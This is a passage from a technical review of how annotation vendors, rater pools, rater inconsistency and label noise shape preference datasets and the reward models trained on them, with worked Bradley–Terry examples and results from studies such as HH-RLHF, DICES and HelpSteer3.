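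The researchers wrote three versions of the instructions: a short text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, and the longer text with pictures. The short version had 168 words on seven slides, and the version with pictures had 961 words on 16. Each annotator worked with only one version. The researchers measured quality with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the annotator's outline and the reference outline, divided by the sum of the two outlines' areas. A perfect outline scores 1. They counted a score of 0 as a severe error.

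| Measure | Median of the four companies | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors with the short text | 307 | 549 |
| Median Dice score with the short text | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Change in severe errors from adding pictures to the longer text | −34.4% | −13.6% |

The odds of a severe error were 0.09 times as high for a company annotator as for a crowdworker, with other factors held constant. A developer that adds a crowd platform alongside a professional vendor to get more independent labels could easily lose more from the extra errors than it gains from the independence.

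The longer text without pictures had no significant effect on quality overall, though severe errors fell by 31.7% at one provider and rose by 14.8% at another. Adding pictures reduced severe errors by 13.6% to 52.3% at all five providers, and helped mainly with difficult images. Every provider had therefore been making some errors that better instructions could prevent, and a developer that switched providers would still have had many of them. The providers all used the versions in the same order, with pictures last, so experience could explain some of the improvement. But the annotators were new each time, and the longer text, used in the middle, had brought no general improvement.

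The same group looked more closely at cost and quality checks in *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024). The two papers report the same number of crowdworkers and probably share much of their data, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. About 20% of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam, meaning deliberately poor work done only for the payment, while the companies delivered none. Every company had more than twice Mechanical Turk's share of images with no missed or invented instruments. The companies cost between 24.5% and 81.5% of the crowd's price, so the most expensive cost more than three times as much as the cheapest for the same images.

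At each company, experienced staff reviewed and corrected the annotators' outlines before delivery. The number of images they changed varied greatly between companies. With the two longer versions of the instructions, this review left the median Dice score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the others. The reviewers worked from the same instructions as the annotators, so they would have had trouble spotting mistakes the instructions had caused. In this experiment, better instructions improved quality much more than the companies' own checks did.

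An image outline can be checked, because the instrument is either there or not. Many preferences have no checkable answer, so the size of these effects can't carry over to preference labels. To treat the companies equally, Rädsch and colleagues also answered no questions about the content of the instructions. A vendor of preference labels normally settles corner cases with its client, so the comparison left out one way that real vendors come to differ. The error rates show how often each company failed, but not whether two companies missed the same instruments.

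Two studies of text come somewhat closer to preference labelling. *LongEval* (2023) reports a qualification task in which workers looked for errors planted in summaries. Mechanical Turk workers were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and freelance writers from Upwork were right 90% of the time. The writers also agreed with each other far more (Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.15). However, high agreement doesn't always accompany high accuracy. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022) compared a small group of carefully screened crowdworkers with workers from another supplier, CloudResearch. The two groups were of similar quality and the screened workers agreed well with each other, but further analysis showed that their ratings weren't necessarily correct.

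### Raters in the United States and India

*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) compared suppliers and countries in the same experiment. Raters judged 990 conversations between people and a chatbot, answering 24 questions about the safety of the chatbot's final reply. The raters came from two pools on different platforms, each with members in the United States and India. In the round the researchers analysed, the larger pool had 72 raters and the smaller one had 24.

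The answers of raters in the United States were significantly closer to each other than to those of raters in India. The paper's abstract also mentions differences between the platforms, but in the detailed results the gap between pools is not statistically significant. On this evidence, a developer that wants different judgements would do better to hire in another country than to hire a second supplier in the same one. But the smaller pool had only 24 raters, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between suppliers.

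In each country, two raters from the smaller pool disagreed on roughly twice as many answers as two raters from the larger pool. A second supplier can therefore add noise without adding a consistently different view.

Google has published what appear to be the same ratings in a larger collection, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*. The part with raters from both India and the United States, DICES-990, has no expert safety labels. DICES-350 has an expert label for each of its 350 conversations, but all its raters lived in the United States. A researcher can therefore measure how often Indian and American raters disagree, but can't use expert labels to tell which group was more often wrong. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues deliberately describe the differences as diversity and don't assume that developers should remove them.

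Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed DICES-990 and seven other safety datasets. They grouped raters' countries into cultural zones from a long-running international survey of values. The zone helped to predict ratings in six of the eight datasets, but on average it explained only about 5% of the variance between raters, about as much as age, gender and ethnicity together.

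That 5% doesn't capture every difference between regions, because the statistical model gives each rater one overall level of strictness. If Indian raters were stricter about religion and American raters stricter about race, the differences could cancel out. When the researchers looked at individual items, they estimated that about 10% were culturally sensitive, meaning that people with certain cultural values consider them unsafe but a process that ignored culture would probably label them safe. A second region would add little for most items, so the developer could reserve it for the sensitive ones. Saakyan and colleagues found that language models can help identify these, although the models weren't reliable substitutes for the raters.

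Results for other groupings are also mixed, and people in the same group don't necessarily share a view. *GRASP* (2023) compared agreement within and between groups in D3, a dataset of offensiveness ratings from 4,300 people around the world. Raters aged 18 to 30 agreed slightly more with each other (0.115) than with older raters (0.107), but those aged 30 to 50 agreed less with each other (0.089) than with everyone else (0.104).

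### Preference datasets from several countries

Datasets of actual preferences now cover more countries, but their designs make it hard to isolate the effect of region. In PRISM, one of the best known, each participant rated responses in their own conversation with a chatbot, so people in two countries never judged the same item. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset, criticises PRISM for covering too narrow a range of values and leaning heavily towards Western countries. If that criticism is right, broad agreement among PRISM's participants would be weak evidence of agreement in the rest of the world.

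*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Translators prepared the same 1,146 prompts in several languages, which makes comparison easier. However, everyone read the task instructions in English, the vendor screened for some knowledge of English, and raters had to explain their choices in English so that the vendor's managers could audit all regions. Because the five groups share a guideline, a vendor and a selection test, they are less separate than five local vendors would be, and none of them includes people who speak no English.

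When raters from two countries disagree, the developer has to decide whether anyone made a mistake. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that people who weigh accuracy, brevity and empathy differently aren't making annotation errors. This is true only if the developer's standard lets raters decide how to weigh those qualities.

The safety questions in DICES suggest a way to tell errors from differences of value. Raters judge, among other things, whether a reply contains demonstrably false or outdated claims and whether it takes up a controversial political topic. If two regions disagree about the false claims, at least one has probably made a factual error that a third person can check, but both may be right about their own country if they disagree about what counts as controversial.

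### Traces of annotators in a model's style

Regional habits may also be detectable in a finished model. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, compared Meta's LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform in Nigeria between the two releases. Chooi generated text with each model before and after the training stage that uses human feedback, then compared how often pairs of adjacent words occurred in these texts, in written Nigerian English and in American English.

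Before that stage, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 were at about the same point between the two kinds of English. During it, LLaMA 2 moved towards Nigerian English and LLaMA 3.1 moved slightly away. After that stage, LLaMA 2 also wrote "it is" where Americans would often write "it's", which fits the formal style that educated Nigerians tend to prefer. If the explanation is right, raters at one source passed on to the model a habit that no developer had asked for.

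But Chooi has no record of Nigerians working on LLaMA 2 and infers it from Meta's probable use of Scale AI. Meta could also have changed much else between the two generations. Chooi acknowledges that the collections of American and Nigerian English may contain different kinds of text. The typical American word pairs include "I was" and "and then", which suggest storytelling, while the Nigerian ones include "such as" and "should be", which suggest essays, so LLaMA 2 might simply have become more formal. The word "delve" appeared only seven times in the LLaMA 2 chat model's output, which gives little support to the popular theory that Nigerian annotators taught chatbots to use it.

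### Do unrelated pools share biases?

Published preference datasets offer some evidence of which biases unrelated pools of raters share. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits raters rewarded in three such datasets: MultiPref, PRISM and votes from a public website where visitors compare chatbots (the "arena" data). Scores are positive for traits that raters tended to favour and negative for traits they tended to reject.

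| Trait of the response | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| More concise | −0.29 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| More structured formatting | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Raters favoured verbose and structured responses in all three datasets, though to different degrees. Politeness and bold text made responses more likely to be preferred in some datasets but had little effect in others. If these patterns reflect the raters, adding a second source of labels could reduce a bias towards bold text, but its raters would probably also favour longer responses. The prompts and models also differed between the datasets, which may explain some of the variation.

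Further evidence on length is mixed. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings, although the survey of participants' priorities hadn't included it. Length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. By contrast, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. A bias that small could hardly explain many shared errors.

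Annotators may have good reason to favour longer responses, which often contain more useful information. To isolate the effect of such features, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite responses, exaggerating one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features, their choices had a slight negative correlation with the exaggerated feature, averaging −0.12. In ordinary training data, however, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

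These results suggest that people mostly reject padding when they compare it with an equally informative short answer, but in ordinary pairs they favor features that often accompany a better answer. A reward model can't easily separate those features from quality. The choices of a reward model trained on such data correlated with the exaggerated features at +0.36 on average. The raters may therefore have made few errors and still taught the model a misleading pattern, which a second vendor with equally careful raters would reproduce. A developer can test for this by sending such rewritten pairs to every source and checking whether any source's raters choose the padded response.

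### Raters who contradict themselves

Some disagreement between vendors arises because the same person would have labeled the same item differently on another day. In the experiment with 990 conversations, 19 raters took part in both rounds, four months apart. Aroyo and colleagues report that 11 of them contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. These counts cover 25 questions per conversation, so they can't be read as error rates, but they show how much raters differ in consistency.

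Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings, both of which use scales of about 100 points. When one person had rated two nearly identical items in PRISM, the scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where the matching prompts had similar meanings but different wording, the figure was 36%. One PRISM participant rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 such contradictions over identical exchanges and judged that 57% concerned content that people were unlikely to have a real opinion about.

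In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Random inconsistency would average out, but raters who share this leniency will lower the average at any vendor that employs them. The link between inconsistency and leniency may be partly an artifact of the rating scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters can look steadier than they are.

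Repetition tests don't detect raters who always pick the longer response, or differences in how raters interpret a term. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will pass these tests, and so will one who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

A developer can work out how much each cause contributes to disagreement by including repeated pairs in the overlap set. Suppose raters contradict their own earlier choice on 15% of pairs, differ from colleagues at the same vendor on 27%, and differ from raters at the other vendor on 30%. With labels coded 0 and 1, each rate is an average squared difference, so the rates can be subtracted. Of the 30 points, 15 would then come from raters' inconsistency with themselves, 12 from lasting differences between individuals, and only 3 from the change of vendor. The repeats should come weeks apart,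 because raters who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

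## How do differences between vendors become noise in a reward model?

When a developer pools labels from several sources, the reward model has to fit all the sources' habits with one set of scores. Those habits therefore conflict even when each item goes to only one source and no item has two conflicting labels.

When two responses differ mainly in length, raters at source A might choose the longer one 80% of the time and raters at source B 30%. If a share p of the labels favours the longer response, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the two scores differ by log(p / (1 − p)).

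| Labels | Share choosing the longer response | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80% | 1.39 |
| B alone | 30% | −0.85 |
| Half from each | 55% | 0.20 |
| 70% from A, 30% from B | 65% | 0.62 |

If the contracts are the same size, the reward model learns a slight preference for length that neither source has. A developer who wanted A's standard has lost most of the signal, and one who wanted B's has a model that ranks the responses in the wrong order. The result also depends on the size of each contract, which the developer probably chose for reasons such as price or capacity.

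A weak preference also takes more data to learn. About 11 labels are enough to distinguish an 80% share from an even split by two standard errors, but a 55% share takes about 400.

### Random assignment and division by domain

The 55% applies only if the prompt and responses don't reveal which source labelled a pair, as when the developer assigns items at random. But if A labels all the programming questions and B all the medical ones, the reward model can learn a difference of 1.39 for programming and −0.85 for medicine. It will then score long answers higher on code and short answers higher on health, even if the only reason is that the two vendors trained their raters differently.

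Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, saw this happen with HH-RLHF, an Anthropic preference dataset. In one part, raters chose the more helpful response, mostly to harmless requests. In the other, they chose the less harmful response, mostly to prompts people wrote to provoke bad behaviour. Reward models trained on both parts learned to recognise the type of prompt and apply the matching standard. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite standard, so the prompt no longer indicated which standard applied.

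Anthropic had chosen its two standards deliberately, so it was harmless for the models to learn when to use each. But a developer with two vendors may not know that the vendors' standards differ.

Dividing items by domain can even make the data look better. In the example with A and B, the best possible reward model correctly predicts 75% of new labels if the sources have separate domains (80% of A's and 70% of B's), but only 55% if the developer assigns items at random. The raters are equally good in both cases. A developer that judges its data by how well the model predicts held-out labels would therefore favour separate domains, even though they build the vendors' habits into the model.

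Partial division has the same effect, but weaker. If A labels 80% of the programming questions and 20% of the medical ones, and B labels the rest, the reward differences are 0.85 and −0.41. A developer that wants the two habits to dilute each other has to assign items at random within each domain. It may also need both vendors to work at the same time. Otherwise they may label responses from different versions of the developer's model, and the reward model could associate each version's style with one vendor's habits.

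### When vendors use the strength scale differently

Vendors can also differ in how readily their raters say "much better" instead of "slightly better". This doesn't matter if the developer discards the strength of each preference before training, as most do. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a dataset with strength labels, compares two ways of using them. If Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's, and m is the recorded strength, the losses are

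margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(Δ)

The margin loss trains the model to separate the scores further when the rater recorded a strong preference. The scaled loss counts a preference of strength 3 three times. *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that the scaled loss is likely to be more robust to mistakes, because raters make more of them on slight preferences, which count for less. That argument depends on all raters meaning the same thing by "slight".

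In the next table, A and B again choose the longer response 80% and 30% of the time and supply half the labels each. One vendor's raters record every preference as a 3, and the other's record every preference as a 1.

| Vendor that records 3 | Reward difference, scaled loss | Reward difference, margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| A | 0.73 | 1.18 |
| B | −0.30 | 0.23 |

The raters make the same choices in every row. But with the scaled loss, the more emphatic vendor supplies three-quarters of the weight, and the reward model scores the longer or the shorter response higher depending on which vendor is more emphatic. With the margin loss, the order stays the same here, but the reward difference still varies by a factor of about five.

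Simulations can miss this problem. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests reward models against "systematic shift noise", which is meant to represent annotators who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. But the simulation moves each affected label up or down one level with equal probability, so the shifts mostly cancel. They wouldn't cancel for a vendor whose raters always exaggerate, because every label would move in the same direction.

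### Hidden context and the Borda count

With two responses, pooling the vendors' labels produces a compromise between the vendors. With three or more, pooling can rank the responses in an order that is hard to justify. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". This can include a rater's identity or mood, as well as the vendor, unless the developer includes the vendor as an input to the model.

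They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats a response drawn at random from the set, where a comparison with itself counts as half a win. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the model can give each response any score.

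One of the paper's examples has three responses, a, b and c. The paper keeps the hidden context abstract, but it could represent three vendors that supply 60%, 30% and 10% of the labels. Each vendor's raters value the responses as shown in the table and always choose the one they value more.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 (60% of labels) | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Vendor 2 (30%) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
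| Vendor 3 (10%) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Response a has by far the highest average value, and it beats both b and c in 60% of comparisons. But the reward model scores b highest, about 0.15 above a, because b beats c 90% of the time and that wide margin raises b's score more than a's narrower wins raise a's. If the developer removed c, the model would rank a first. The ranking of two good responses can therefore depend on which weaker responses the developer included.

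A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head-to-head, and a well-known objection to the Borda count is that it can fail to elect one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every way of training on preferences is a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not the developer meant to choose one. It also notes that the analogy with voting is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce endless responses and changes as the developer collects data.

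The Borda count can also reward dishonest labels. If vendor 1's raters claimed to prefer c to b, b's count would fall to 0.40 and their favourite, a, would come first. An outside vendor rarely cares which response wins, but an in-house team that wants the model to adopt its own style might care.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a reward model still ranks responses by their average value if hidden context disturbs each response's value independently and with the same distribution. Individual errors may come close to meeting this condition, but a source effect usually doesn't, because it depends on features such as length and so raises some responses' values and lowers others'. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, identify a similar assumption behind the Bradley–Terry model, that the difference between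 an annotator's biases towards the two responses is drawn independently from the same distribution for every comparison. If all of one vendor's raters favour long answers, the draws are no longer independent.

More data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose everyone values response a at 0, while half the raters value response b at 3 and the other half value it at −1. Then b is better on average. If the values for b are 1 and −3 instead, a is better on average. Exactly half the raters choose b in both cases, so no method that uses only the choices can tell them apart. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long raters take to choose, because the time contains information about how strongly they feel.

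A developer may not want to maximise average value anyway. In the example, a's high average comes entirely from vendor 1, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count gives extreme values less weight. In real datasets, the ranking will follow the theorem only approximately, because most responses appear in a single comparison and the model must estimate their scores from similar responses.

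### Detecting hidden context

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, which describe a normal distribution. If raters prefer response a to response b, the loss is

loss = −log Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²) )

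where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some raters love and others reject should get a large s. The researchers summarise a dataset with

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of s²)

A value near 1 means that the prompt and response text accounts for nearly all the variation in scores, and the lower the value, the more of that variation comes from factors outside the model's input.

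They tested this on the relabelled HH-RLHF data, using reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A second version of the method spread each response's score over ten fixed levels.

| Training labels | r², mean and deviation | r², ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² fell when the data mixed two standards. But the ten-level version gave 0.53 for harmlessness alone, the same as the other version gave for the mixture, so an r² means little by itself. A developer would have to train the same kind of model on each vendor's labels separately and check whether r² falls when the labels are pooled. The test was also easy, because helpfulness and harmlessness often favour opposite responses. Two vendors with slightly different views on length would produce a much smaller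 fall.

In the same experiment, the researchers gave ordinary reward models pairs with one safe response and one "jailbroken" response, in which a trick in the prompt had led a language model to produce something harmful. The model trained only on harmlessness preferred the jailbroken response in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on both harmlessness and helpfulness. A vendor that is strict about safety could similarly lose much of its influence if the developer pools its labels with labels from a vendor that rewards helpfulness.

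The method detects hidden context but doesn't identify the groups behind it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses, not just choices between two. A developer that records which vendor gave each label can compare vendors without solving this problem, but it won't see different groups within a vendor.

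### What random label noise does

Reward models cope fairly well with labels that are wrong at random. If a share p of careful raters would choose a response and the developer then flips a random share f of the labels, the share choosing it becomes

f + (1 − 2f)p

If f is below 50%, a response that most raters prefer still has a majority, but a smaller one. The last column of the table shows roughly how many labels a developer needs to detect the preference equally reliably.

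| Labels flipped | An 80% share becomes | Reward difference | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25 |
| 45% | 53% | 0.12 | 100 |

This may explain why noise does little damage at first and a lot later. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the damage on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of the true standard, made between 5% and 50% of its preferences wrong, and trained a language model with 770 million parameters on the result. They trained it with direct preference optimisation, which uses the pairs directly, without a separate reward model, but has a loss of the same form as a reward model's.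 They then counted how often the gold model scored the trained model's responses higher than its responses from before this training.

When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, training still gave a slight net benefit. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work that found 19–37% of crowdworkers' preferences to be wrong, so many real datasets may already be near the point where extra noise does much more harm. Adding a noisy second vendor to such a dataset would do more damage than the vendor's error rate suggests.

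Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that accuracy is largely unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are wrong. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The lowest figure came from the base version of Llama 2 on HH-RLHF, and the other 15 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 85%. These percentages make the models look better than they are, because random guessing is right half the time. A model with a best accuracy of 65% that kept 79% of it would be right on only 51% of pairs.

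Noise changed the models' confidence more than their accuracy. When Shen and colleagues added noise, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, as the formula implies. On one dataset, 30% noise even reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086. A developer that tracks only accuracy can therefore miss a good deal of noise.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found the same gap between accuracy and confidence when it swapped labels in HH-RLHF at random. The average difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores halved with 16% of the labels swapped for a model based on DeBERTa, and with 33% for one based on the larger Gemma 2. The noise also strengthened the correlation between a response's length and its score, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, although the two figures may come from different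 correlation measures. With half the labels swapped, they contain no information about quality, yet the scores still followed length. Random errors at a careless vendor might therefore strengthen a bias that its raters don't have.

Sun and colleagues varied the error rate from 5% to 38%, a range they consider realistic for people. They trained each reward model on 40,000 simulated labels, with more errors on pairs whose responses were similar in quality. To test each reward model, they had it pick the best of 500 responses and scored its pick with a gold model. The standard Bradley–Terry model did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. At higher error rates, its score fell more than that of a simpler classifier that predicts, for each response separately, whether it won its comparison.

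The same paper shows why a developer shouldn't compare vendors' error rates when the vendors labeled different items. In one of its calculations, a rater's accuracy rises from 67.5% of pairs to 77.8% when the spread in the responses' quality doubles. A vendor that happens to get more varied pairs will therefore look more accurate even if its raters are no better.

Extra labels can compensate for random noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models on 300,000 simulated comparisons, 33.6% of which had the wrong label. Performance followed the same overall trend as without noise, though slightly less tightly. The paper suggests that noisy data needs more comparisons before the errors average out.

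### Why habits do more damage than random errors

All these experiments used errors that don't favour any particular kind of response. Gao and colleagues tested three types of noise, found that they did similar harm and concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But with all three types, the better response in each pair was still more likely to win, as it is with the coin-flipping rater that Liu and colleagues use to model carelessness. A source effect can make the worse response more likely to win.

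Suppose the worse response in 20% of pairs contains padding that makes it longer. Raters at one vendor are wrong on a random 20% of all pairs. Raters at another always choose the padded response and make no other mistakes.

| Labels | Labels wrong | Correct on padded pairs | Correct on other pairs | What the model learns about padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 20% | 80% | 80% | It makes a response worse |
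| Padding habit | 20% | 0% | 100% | It makes a response better |
| Half from each vendor | 20% | 40% | 90% | It makes a response better |

The error rate is 20% in every row, but with enough data the first reward model ranks all the pairs correctly, while the other two are wrong on every padded pair. The first vendor would even look worse on held-out labels, because random mistakes are harder to predict than a consistent habit. The best possible model predicts 80% of the first vendor's labels and 100% of the second's.

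*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about raters whose judgement shifts with their working conditions. This bias pushes labels in one direction on certain kinds of prompt, and raters in the same conditions may share it. The paper predicts that the reward model will learn the bias, and argues that larger datasets do not reliably prevent this. Its evidence comes mostly from research on other kinds of machine learning, so the size of the effect in preference data remains uncertain.

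Optimisation will amplify some habits more than others. A language model can pad almost any response, but a habit that affects only questions about Portuguese tax law will rarely apply.

### Confidence on contested pairs

In the example at the start, the two sources' disagreement reduced the reward difference to 0.20. A developer might hope to find the pairs its vendors disagree on by looking for such small differences. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models give smaller reward differences when annotators disagree, using two datasets with several labels per pair. Annotators disagreed about which response was better, beyond slight preferences, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The paper attributes most of this disagreement to taste or unclear prompts. In a sample of the disputed pairs, length contributed to the disagreement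 in about 40% of cases, and factual or other errors did in 14% for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2.

They trained reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model, which predicted HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, scored the two responses almost as far apart when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses as when they agreed on the winner. The average difference was 1.34 for the disputed pairs and 1.57 for the agreed ones, compared with 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie.

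The researchers also measured how well each model separated disputed pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, every annotator's label | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean and deviation | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean and deviation | 0.62 | 0.58 |
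| Zhang and colleagues' five-level classifier | – | 0.65 |

Small score differences did not help identify disputed pairs, even when the model had trained on every annotator's label. This doesn't contradict the pooling example, because that example assumes that the model fits the exact share of labels for each kind of pair. A real model can do so only if it recognises which pairs annotators will dispute. Otherwise, it applies what it learned from other pairs and may strongly favour, say, the more detailed answer.

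The models that output a range of scores did better, but still missed many disputes. The version from Siththaranjan and colleagues chose the annotators' preferred response only 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with 66% and 68% for the standard model trained on majority labels. Zhang and colleagues' version, which also learns from ties and preference strengths, avoided that loss of accuracy. The disputes in these datasets are between individual annotators, and a consistent difference between two vendors might be easier for a model to learn. Until someone tests that, a developer has better reason to look for disagreement in an overlap set than in its reward model's scores.

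## What happened when reward models were trained on labels from different sources?

Researchers have trained reward models on labels from different vendors, groups of raters and public datasets, but the prompts, languages or instructions usually changed along with the source. This makes it easier to see that sources differ than to find out why. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which several vendors labelled the same prompts and researchers trained a separate reward model on each vendor's labels.

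### Two vendors and four subsets

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest case, an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 preference pairs. Scale AI managed the raters for three English subsets, and the translation company Translated managed those for a fourth, in 13 other languages. More than 6,400 raters took part.

| Subset | Vendor | Pairs | Source of prompts | Added instructions | Agreement (κ) |
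|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | 18,638 | WildChat | None | 0.896 |
| STEM | Scale AI | 4,918 | WildChat | None | 0.894 |
| Code | Scale AI | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Check comments and coding style | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | Translated | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Penalise answers in the wrong language | 0.857 |

WildChat and ShareGPT are collections of real conversations with chatbots. The agreement figures are weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

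These figures are far above the 0.3 to 0.5 that Wong and colleagues cite as typical for preference ratings, partly because the researchers calculated them after removing outliers. Three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero, and the researchers kept only the three labels closest to one another. If five raters gave −2, 1, 2, 2 and 3, they would discard the −2. They dropped the whole pair if the three remaining labels were still more than two points apart.

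The lower kappa for the Multilingual subset doesn't necessarily mean that Translated's raters disagreed more. Kappa measures agreement relative to chance, and random pairs of labels differ less when raters stay near the middle of the scale, so the same amount of disagreement gives a lower kappa. Judging by the published spread of the scores, the average squared difference between two raters was about 0.9 in both the General and Multilingual subsets.

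### Bold and hedged judgements

The two vendors' raters used the scale differently. In Scale AI's subsets, the overall scores cluster around −2 and 2, which stand for "better", while in Translated's subset they cluster around 0. Raters couldn't choose 0, so an overall score of 0 usually means that they slightly preferred different responses.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI might explicitly or implicitly train its annotators to give stronger judgements. The guideline based the strength of a preference on the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings: 0 to 1 point for "slightly better", 1 to 2 points for "better" and 2 or more for "much better". An annotator who saw a difference of one point could correctly record either "slightly better" or "better", so two vendors could follow the guideline and still train their annotators to choose different labels.

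Their other explanation is that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses differed less in quality. ShareGPT's conversations date from before April 2023, when chatbots were weaker in languages other than English, so users may have kept their requests simple. But the Code prompts also came from ShareGPT, and Scale AI's raters expressed strong preferences on those, so the source of the prompts can't be the whole explanation. Requests for code may still have been harder than the multilingual ones.

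These habits affected training because NVIDIA used the scaled loss, which gives strong preferences more weight. The Multilingual subset made up 20% of the pairs, but the spread of its scores suggests that it carried only about 17% of the weight, or slightly less, when NVIDIA pooled all the data.

### Separate and pooled reward models

The researchers trained reward models on different combinations of the subsets, all starting from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. They tested the models on two benchmarks that measure how often a model scores a correct response above an incorrect one. RM-Bench varies the length and formatting of the responses, and JudgeBench uses difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

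| Training labels | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| General only | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| STEM only | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Code only | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| All three Scale AI subsets (English model) | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Translated's subset (Multilingual model) | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| All four subsets (pooled model) | 78.5 | 68.9 |

A reward model trained on Scale AI's three English subsets together scored higher on both benchmarks than models trained on any one of them. Adding Translated's Multilingual subset lowered the scores by 1.4 and 4.8 points. The model trained on all four subsets also scored lower than the one trained on the Multilingual subset alone, which had a fifth as many training pairs, though the difference on JudgeBench was only half a point. Models trained on the Multilingual subset and any two of the English subsets also scored lower on both benchmarks than the model trained on all three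 English subsets, but they had fewer English pairs.

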